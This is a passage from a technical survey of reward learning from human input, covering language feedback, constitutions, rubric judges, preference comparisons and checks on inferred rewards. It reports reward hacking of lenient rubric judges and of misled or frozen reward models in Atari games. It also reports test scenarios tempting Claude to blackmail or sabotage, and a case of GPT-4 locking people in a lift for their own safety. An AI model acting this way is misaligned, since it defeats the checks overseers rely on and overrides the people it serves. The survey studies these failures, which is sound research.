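The pragmatic listener performs inverse reward design (IRD), treating the message as the proxy reward and the current patch as the training environment. The important difference is that IRD assumes the designer considers only the training environment, while a speaker can also talk about things outside the current patch.

That freedom lets the owner use a warning to tell the robot about a weight that no behaviour on the training field could reveal. Suppose the delivery robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and its owner can say either "avoid lava" or "lava is fine". If the owner is thinking of the later field of dirt and lava, and β is 1, they will almost certainly give the warning if the weight is −10, give it with a probability of 2% if the weight is 0, and almost never give it if the weight is +10. After hearing the warning,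 the robot gives −10 a probability of 98%. It then keeps to the dirt even if it plans with the average weight, whereas under IRD it needed worst-case planning to do so.

The robot cannot tell from the warning exactly how bad lava is. If it were deciding whether the reward for lava was −3 or −10, the warning would raise the probability of −10 only from 50% to 53%, because the owner would probably give the warning in either case.

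The inference also depends on which situations the robot thinks its owner had in mind. If it assumes the owner was thinking only of the training field, both messages lead to the same behaviour there, so the warning teaches it nothing. Assuming too much foresight can also mislead it. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that read general lessons into remarks about a single patch did worse than a literal listener. Inferring the speaker's horizon along with the reward avoided this problem.

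### When people use their own words

Having people choose advice from a menu removes most of the difficulty of understanding language. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) instead let people type whatever they liked. In each of 104 pairs, one person, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent comments after each round. The comments included praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, a description in 34% and a remark about what the learner should have done in 6%.

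Their system estimated how positive each remark was and which features it concerned, then fitted reward weights to the results. In live sessions with new teachers, a version that interpreted remarks literally averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score. A version with two assumptions about what people leave unsaid averaged 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, averaged 44.3%.

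One assumption was that a neutral phrase such as "pink circles" is a recommendation. That suited this game, but the same rule would treat a shout of "Lava!" as a recommendation too. A neural network trained on the conversations averaged 35.0% and misinterpreted negative descriptions. These were rare in its training data, but many safety warnings take that form.

### Written critiques of a model's answers

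Current language models understand such remarks far better, and developers use written advice in several ways.

| Form of advice | What people supply | Who interprets it | How it affects training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Comments on one answer | The model being trained | The model revises its answer and learns from the revision |
| Principles | A document that covers many situations | A model acting as critic, editor or judge | The judgements and revised answers become training data |
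| Rubric | A weighted checklist for one question, often drafted by a model | A model acting as judge | The score becomes the reward |

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer well on the first attempt, when no critic is available. During training, the model writes an answer, reads a critique and tries again. In one method, self-distillation, it learns to produce the better second answers on the first attempt, while in the other it learns to predict the critique. The table compares both methods with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the score.

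| Test | Original model | Score only | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Replacing each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a larger language model wrote all the critiques, so the experiment does not show how well a model learns what a particular person wants.

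The critiques also leave the objective unchanged. Self-distillation reinforces a second answer according to

score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose a critic tells the delivery robot to avoid lava, but the reward still ignores lava. The first plan, through the lava, scores −4, and the revised plan, over the dirt, scores −8. The difference is −4, so training makes the safer plan less likely. Critiques used this way have the same limitation as most of the advice in the previous section.

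### Written principles

Written principles can affect the objective itself because a model uses them to decide which answers are better. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the original constitutional AI procedure, in which people write a list of principles. A model criticises answers in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the model being trained revises them. Later, a model judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and reinforcement learning uses those judgements.

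Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced its list of separate principles in January 2026 with a longer document that explains the reasons for them. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. The company expects the reasons to help Claude in situations that no rule anticipated, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions where predictability matters most.

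An experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) supports the emphasis on reasons. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

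Another set of examples, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked as well with much less data. The most important step in making these examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 times as high. The training therefore depended heavily on how Claude interpreted the constitution.

Different models can interpret the same document differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two models agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers designed the questions to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday requests is probably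 higher. Some disagreements came from unclear wording, and the researchers also found principles that contradicted each other.

A single model can also interpret a rule in a way its author would probably not have wanted. In a scenario from He and colleagues, GPT-4 was told that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

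Two remedies borrowed from law both made judgements significantly more consistent across 5,000 real conversations. One is to rewrite rules that judges interpret differently, and the other is to tell judges which method of interpretation to use. Consistent judges can share a misreading, so someone should also check a sample of the judgements against what the rule's author meant.

### Rubrics as rewards

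A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for stating both the dose and how often to take it, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that states the dose but not how often to take it, and meets the other two criteria, should score 0.5, but a lenient judge that accepts the dose alone would give it 1.

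*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out, but a model in training can learn to exploit the bias.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

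Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of these mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in 29%, it accepted something related but too imprecise.

Even a judge that reads every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's medical answers before and after training with the better judge. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

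The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. A false statement that no criterion covers doesn't lower the model's score, just as lava with a weight of 0 didn't lower the robot's reward. Rubrics that doctors had written for another test, HealthBench, put less of their weight, 76%, on including things.

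Having a language model write the rubric does not solve this, since *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which such rubrics omitted essential criteria and poor answers earned full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific errors, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but have not yet tested whether these changes help.

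## Learning from comparisons, and how the other inputs measure up

A rubric can reward a bad answer because nobody listed what was wrong with it. Someone comparing two answers only has to recognise the better one. These comparisons are now a standard part of training language models, so an engineer considering demonstrations, drafts or advice should know what comparisons would provide instead.

### From judgements to a reward function

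Preference-based learning repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system picks pairs of recordings of its behaviour.
2. A person marks the better recording in each pair.
3. The system fits a reward function, known as a reward model, to all the judgements so far.
4. The agent trains on the reward model, which produces new behaviour to compare.

The third step needs a human model. Nearly all systems use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

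P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward of recording A. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. The probability depends only on the difference in reward. A lead of 1 point gives a recording a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting who will win.

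Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from the study of everyday choices, such as how to travel around a city. Suppose the judge perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the judgements as probable as possible. Suppose the delivery robot's reward model starts with the designer's weights, −1 for a move and 0 for a lava cell, and a judge prefers the dirt route to the lava route. The model initially gives that judgement a probability of 0.018. With the move weight fixed and a step size of 1, the first adjustment lowers the lava weight from 0 to −1.96, and the second lowers it to −3.00. The dirt route now scores 2 points more than the lava route, and the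 judgement has a probability of 0.88. With only this judgement to fit, the lava weight would keep falling, so engineers limit the size of the rewards or stop when predictions on held-back judgements get worse.

### One judgement about lava

A robot that keeps a posterior can learn a lot from the same judgement. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and β is 1.

| Lava weight | Probability before | Dirt route's lead | Chance that the judge prefers dirt | Probability after |
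|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | 16 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 0 | 1/3 | −4 | 1.8% | 2% |
| +10 | 1/3 | −24 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If the judge makes more mistakes and β is 0.2, the probability of −10 rises only to 75%.

The designer's draft could not settle this question, because all three candidates predicted the same behaviour on a training field without lava. The comparison settles it because one of the recordings shows lava. Two recordings from the training field would have left each candidate at one in three. The comparison therefore depended on somebody thinking of lava, as did the owner's spoken warning in the previous section, which also raised the probability of −10 to 98%.

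### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had already trained agents on people's ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems or with hand-chosen features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used neural networks for the policy and the reward model. Their judges watched two clips of one to two seconds each and could choose one, call them equal or decline to compare them. Most judges were contractors who had read only a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Judges took three to five seconds on average to answer.

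| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Typically only slightly worse than with a simulated, error-free judge, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often below training on the game score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
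| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and nobody had to write one or demonstrate a backflip. The researchers themselves judged the behavior in these tasks and in two of the eight robot tasks. Each result with human judges on the robot tasks and Atari games comes from a single training run.

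Training on human judgments sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it has little to learn from. The judges rewarded any progress towards passing, which helped the agent learn. Human judgments worked less well in Q*bert, where the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

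Fitting the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training worked badly. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. The early clips had shown only a small part of what could happen in the game. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep judging clips while the agent learns.

They also tested comparisons against numerical scores, using a simulated judge. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. They used comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

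### The move to language models

By 2019, OpenAI researchers were applying the method to language models, at first to control the style of short texts and to produce summaries. In 2022, the company used it to train models to follow instructions, and ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained the same way. The method suits language because no simple program can measure whether an answer is helpful, but a reader can often tell which of two answers is better.

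Zeng and colleagues describe the procedure that became standard. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. For example, if a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, people would prefer an answer that suggests a polite apology and a new deadline to one that suggests saying that the student was busy. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores a prompt and an answer together. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization, the method that PARED competed with, skips the reward model.

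Judges compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the reward model's score for every answer to that prompt would not change any predicted judgement. The scores can therefore be used to rank answers to one prompt, but a higher score on a different prompt does not mean a better answer.

### What makes comparisons attractive

A judge needs little skill at the task, and the robot can choose which routes to compare. Suppose the delivery robot knows that lava is bad but considers weights of −3 and −10 equally likely. Another judgement that the 8-move dirt route beats the lava route would add little, since that answer is likely under either weight. The robot could instead show the judge a short route with one lava cell and a dirt route that is 6 moves longer. If the judge prefers the longer route, the probability of −10 rises from 50% to 95%.

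With comparisons, people also judge the robot's behaviour rather than demonstrate their own. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a reward inferred from their driving would be too aggressive, even if it explained every manoeuvre perfectly.

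Choosing good questions is harder when the reward function is a neural network than when it has only a few weights. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed judges the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. A later team, whose Atari experiments are described below, found no improvement from this method and went back to random clips.

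### Little information and misled judges

One comparison provides at most one bit. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues estimate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. They add that judges give the same answer whether the two clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. Reward models can infer the size of a difference from how often judges make mistakes, but this takes many judgements of similar pairs.

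Some questions that look informative in theory are useless in practice. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph. A choice between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would halve that range, but nobody can feel the difference. If owners prefer the speed closer to their ideal, a choice between 22 and 28 mph also splits the range at 25 mph and is much easier to make.

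A judge who misunderstands a recording can do more damage than one who cannot answer. Suppose the video makes lava look like dirt, so the judge prefers the shorter route across the lava. At β = 1, that answer lowers the probability of the true weight, −10, from one in three to about one in 18 million. Christiano and colleagues protected their system against such mistakes by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time. The probability then drops only to 2.6%. But one correct judgement also raises it less, to 89% instead of 98%, though a second brings it to 99%.

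This protects the robot from occasional slips but not from a video that misleads every judge in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues found both kinds of error in their Atari experiments. Their human judges mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered little in most games. A bigger problem in some games was that judges rewarded what looked like good play. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

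### Total reward or good decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that judges compare the total reward in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Bradley Knox, one of the inventors of TAMER, and colleagues proposed that people judge the decisions instead. Their model replaces total reward with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting,

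regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward available from a state onwards. The model predicts that people prefer the clip with less regret.

The table shows the difference for three clips of the delivery robot, each two moves long. The first two clips adapt an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

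| Clip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the drop-off point on dirt | −2 | 0 |
| Drives away from the drop-off point on dirt | −2 | 4 |
| Starts on a lawn and leaves it by the best route, crossing one grass cell | −4 | 0 |

A judge who compares total reward has no preference between driving towards the drop-off point and driving away from it, while one who compares regret prefers driving towards it 98% of the time. They also disagree about the last two clips. The judge who compares total reward has an 88% chance of preferring the robot that drives away, because the robot that leaves the lawn started in a worse place. The judge who compares regret has a 98% chance of preferring the robot that leaves the lawn.

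Knox and colleagues found that regret described real people's preferences better than total reward did, and that rewards learned with it led to better performance. The finding fits the evidence behind COACH, whose trainers judged an action by whether it improved on what the learner usually did. But using regret takes more computation, since the algorithm has to work out the best possible behaviour under every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues left its use with deep learning to future work.

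*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats that as the reward. For the delivery robot, a move towards the drop-off point would get 0 and a move away would get −2. This is potential shaping with V as the potential, so the best route on the same field stays the best. But if the drop-off point moves to the opposite side, the robot loses 2 points for each move towards the new location and nothing for each move towards the old one.

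Engineers can avoid much of this problem by showing complete trips from the same starting point. Both trips then have the same V(start) and no reward left to earn at the end, so the two models predict the same judgements. Judges of language models already compare complete answers to the same prompt. The risk is greater for short clips that start in different places, like those Christiano and colleagues used.

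### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine Atari games. An expert tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, which took 12 to 84 minutes to play. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings. It then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours to make at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour. One version also added pairs automatically, treating a clip of the expert as better than a clip of the early agent.

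In most runs, a program that knew the game score did the judging. The table gives average scores for six games with this simulated judge.

| Game | Expert | 6,800 comparisons only | Demonstrations, 6,800 comparisons and automatic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
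| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most where an agent rarely finds anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. With demonstrations and automatic pairs, the agent scored about 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, compared with expert averages of 33,220 and 72,415. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

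Weak demonstrations did harm. In Enduro, the expert played poorly, and the agent did better without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the best tactic, sending the ball behind the wall, but the automatic pairs still trained the reward model to favour the expert's play.

Comparisons in turn improved on pure imitation. The combination beat imitation in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in all but Private Eye according to its results section. But imitation was a weak baseline, because it is known to do badly in most Atari games.

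The researchers also trained new agents on finished reward models without further judgements. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. When judging continued during training, any such drops were temporary, because judges could mark the exploit as bad once it became common.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on a robot arm

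*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes DemPref, a system that uses the same two inputs to infer a handful of feature weights instead of training a network. The person first steers the robot through the task, and the system turns these demonstrations into starting probabilities for the weights. It then generates two new trajectories and asks the person to rank them together with the demonstration. If a new trajectory ranks first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question, so the person always has at least one reasonable option.

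The earlier example with two fields shows why the inputs complement each other. Demonstrations on the training field cannot distinguish the true weights from 0 per move and −1 per grass cell, but the two pairs favour different routes on the other field. If both pairs start out equally likely and a judge prefers the grass route there, the probability of the true pair rises to 95%. The robot can choose this comparison to ask about because the demonstrations have already narrowed the possibilities to weights that differ by 1.

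In simulation, DemPref needed significantly fewer questions than a method that used comparisons alone. In a study with 15 people and a real arm with seven joints, training took each person about 30 minutes. Participants rated the robot as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by IRL, and preferred using DemPref. The study compared DemPref only with IRL from demonstrations, so the evidence that it beats comparisons alone comes from simulated users.

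Bıyık and colleagues later proved that collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards is the most efficient order, because the robot can adapt its questions, but not the demonstrations, to what it has already learned. They also replaced DemPref's method of choosing questions, which tended to produce pairs that people found hard to tell apart. The new method looks for questions whose answers are uncertain to the robot but clear to the person.

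### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six inputs in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and motorway driving. The inputs are ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a recorded clip, descriptions, and comparisons between two descriptions. For each input, the researchers generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, fitted a reward model and trained agents on it. They simulated all the feedback instead of collecting it from people, deriving ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward and taking demonstrations and corrections from agents already trained on that reward.

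Both kinds of description generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other inputs matched or beat comparisons in many environments. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added errors. With less feedback, comparisons remained relatively efficient, while ratings and descriptions lost more of their usefulness.

Although descriptions did well in this experiment, engineers shouldn't necessarily ask people for them. Each description gave the average true reward of a group of similar states and actions as a number. A person who could supply 10,000 such numbers would hardly need an inferred reward function. The advice systems described earlier worked with much vaguer statements, such as "keep off the grass".

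Averaging the reward models for all six inputs performed as well as the best single input on HalfCheetah, a running robot, but helped little or not at all with a walking robot. In a preliminary test on a version of HalfCheetah, averaging any two inputs other than corrections worked better than using either alone. Including corrections, the weakest input in that test, made the average perform worse. Adding more kinds of input therefore isn't enough if the system can't identify which ones are reliable.

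### Four inputs across many environments

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by how many reward functions each one rules out. The simulated teacher has access to the true reward and never makes a mistake.

In a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions at every budget from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. A demonstration of 8 moves, with four directions available at each step, shows that each move was at least as good as its three alternatives, which gives 24 comparisons between moves. A single trajectory comparison shows only that one trajectory beats another. With 15 to 20 pieces of feedback, trajectory comparisons ruled out nearly as many reward functions as demonstrations did. Corrections and emergency stops soon began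 to repeat information they had already provided.

With unlimited feedback, the order of the feedback types changes, and comparisons rule out the most reward functions. Comparing the best route with every alternative gives all the information in a perfect demonstration, and comparisons can also rank the bad routes against one another. But even unlimited feedback from one environment may not be enough to identify the reward (see the earlier section on identifiability).

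Larian and colleagues therefore tested the choice of environments as well. They generated 50 grid worlds containing lava, each with the same true reward but a different layout, and kept 10 for testing. One teacher picked the environments that would rule out the most reward functions, then the most informative feedback within them. The other had the same budget but picked feedback at random from all the training environments. Rewards learned from the first teacher led to almost perfect behaviour in the test environments, while those learned from the second led to behaviour that was clearly worse than optimal with every kind of input.

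| Input | Environments used by the selective teacher | Environments used by the random teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The two teachers used almost the same number of environments for comparisons, so the selective teacher's advantage came from which environments and pairs it chose. With random choices, even emergency stops were more informative than comparisons. A stop usually came just before the robot entered lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. For example, if 5% of recorded trajectories cross lava, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one that does and one that doesn't, so a judge would have to compare about ten pairs to reveal anything clear about lava.

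An engineer cannot copy the selective teacher exactly, because that teacher uses the true reward to make its choices. The closest practical substitute is to choose environments where the candidate rewards lead to different behavior, as He and Dragan did with their driving layouts.

### Choosing and ordering the inputs

These results suggest the following order for an engineer who can ask for more than one kind of input:

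1. **Choose the environments.** Include the hazards and trade-offs that matter, since no input can reveal the weight of something that neither the recordings nor the person's words ever mention.
2. **Collect what people can offer unprompted.** This means a few demonstrations, a draft reward if someone has one, and warnings about known dangers.
3. **Ask for comparisons where the remaining candidates disagree.** Show differences that a person can see, and use complete trips from the same start where possible.
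4. **Keep asking while the agent trains.** New behaviour can expose loopholes that the first recordings did not contain.

The proof by Bıyık and colleagues covers only demonstrations and questions, but the same reasoning applies to drafts and warnings, because the robot can use them to choose better questions. Language-model developers follow a similar order when they fine-tune on example answers before collecting comparisons.

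Demonstrations are worth skipping when the available people do the task badly, as in Enduro, or want the machine to behave differently from them, as when they want a car to drive more cautiously than they do. There is also less reason to start with demonstrations when people make many mistakes while giving them. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation that comparisons were more informative in that case.

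The engineer also has to decide when the robot should stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues have it stop once the expected value of another answer is less than the value of the person's time. When the delivery robot considers all three lava weights equally likely, asking a judge to compare the dirt and lava routes is expected to provide 0.88 bits of information. Once the judge has preferred the dirt route, asking again is expected to provide only 0.12 bits, so the judge's time is better used on a pair that tests something else.

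## Checking an inferred reward before relying on it

Once the questioning ends, the engineer must decide whether to rely on the inferred reward. The least demanding checks reuse data people have already supplied. Others need a trusted reward for comparison, a new training run, new environments or more of people's time.

### Predicting choices that people have already made

Before fitting the reward, the engineer sets aside some of the demonstrations or comparisons, then tests how well the fitted reward predicts them. This quick test shows whether a network has memorised its training examples, or a feature list omits something people clearly cared about. People disagree, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. Ma and colleagues found that ten people familiar with Gran Turismo agreed with one another 79% of the time when judging pairs of racing agents.

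A good score on a dataset shows only that the inferred reward works for the kind of behaviour in that dataset. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that training an agent on the reward changes how the agent behaves. The agent seeks out whatever the reward rates most highly, including behaviour that is rated highly by mistake and barely appears in the data.

Suppose 1,000 held-out comparisons come from the delivery robot's fields, and ten of them are between the lava route and the dirt route. A reward that ignores lava can predict the other 990 correctly and score 99%. But a robot trained on it will drive through the lava every time it crosses the field with those two routes, losing 16 points per trip, so the reward has high regret despite its low error.

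More data of the same kind doesn't help much. If a reward predicts 300 random comparisons without a mistake, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for behaviour like that in the recordings. Engineers learn more by scoring rare and dangerous situations separately, which in this example would reveal ten mistakes out of ten.

### Comparing two reward functions directly

Researchers who build a benchmark know the true reward and can compare a learned one with it. The numerical difference between the two is not a reliable measure of whether they lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the agent's behaviour the same, while rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for a lava cell are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour.

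Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which cancels such harmless differences in two steps. It first converts each reward R into

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. This removes potential shaping, because the added terms cancel each state's potential. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the converted rewards over a chosen set of steps:

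distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so the distance is also unaffected by a constant that the conversion can leave behind, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes.

Suppose reward A gives the delivery robot 1 point for each step that ends near the drop-off point. Reward B adds potential-based shaping to A, with a potential of 10 near the drop-off point and 0 far from it. There is no discounting, and random states are equally likely to be near or far.

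| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Either reward after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Far to near | 1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Near to far | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Near to near | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The conversion reduces the distance from 0.36, where the correlation is 0.74, to 0. The difference has to be cancelled because partial identifiability often prevents an algorithm from learning which of two such rewards the person has. A distance that counted the difference would penalise the algorithm for something that has no effect on the best behaviour.

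EPIC can miss errors outside the steps chosen for the comparison. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward matches the true one except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on the steps of an agent moving at random, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than two learned rewards that produced good agents. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers mixed in steps from an expert, the distance rose to 0.397, because the agent then often got past the wall and wandered.

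Broad coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's conversion evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike those in its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

A small EPIC distance limits regret only loosely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.07 guarantees at best that the agent loses less than about 110 times the typical size of one step's reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore designed distances that also account for how the environment behaves, and proved that a small distance of this kind is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. These distances cancel one more harmless difference, which arises when reward is shifted between random outcomes without changing the average. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86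 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

The engineer has to recalculate these distances for each environment, and estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimate for the opposite reward was still larger, at 1.71. The estimates are therefore better for ranking rewards than for setting a threshold for accepting them.

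Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a true reward to compare an inferred one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to those that agree. Disagreement shows that at least one reward is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence, because methods that all used data without lava may all produce rewards that ignore it.

### Training a new agent from scratch

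Many methods train an agent and a reward together. The agent can end up behaving well even if the final reward could not be used to train another agent from scratch. The engineer can check this by freezing the reward and training a new agent on it.

Gleave and colleagues did this in their maze, and again after moving the wall. The table gives average true returns, where higher is better.

| Reward | Agent trained with the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
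|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, is meant to produce a reusable reward. The agents it trained while learning the reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the learned reward failed even in the same maze. The learned rewards were probably reasonable along the paths the original agents took and wrong elsewhere.

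Rewards learned from comparisons can fail in the same way. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A simulated judge made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

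More practice improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from bad running to good, whereas with 8 million nearly all of them showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that with 8 million steps the reward fitted good running too closely and gave poor guidance to an agent that could not yet run. Extra practice did not have this effect in a simple 10-by-10 grid.

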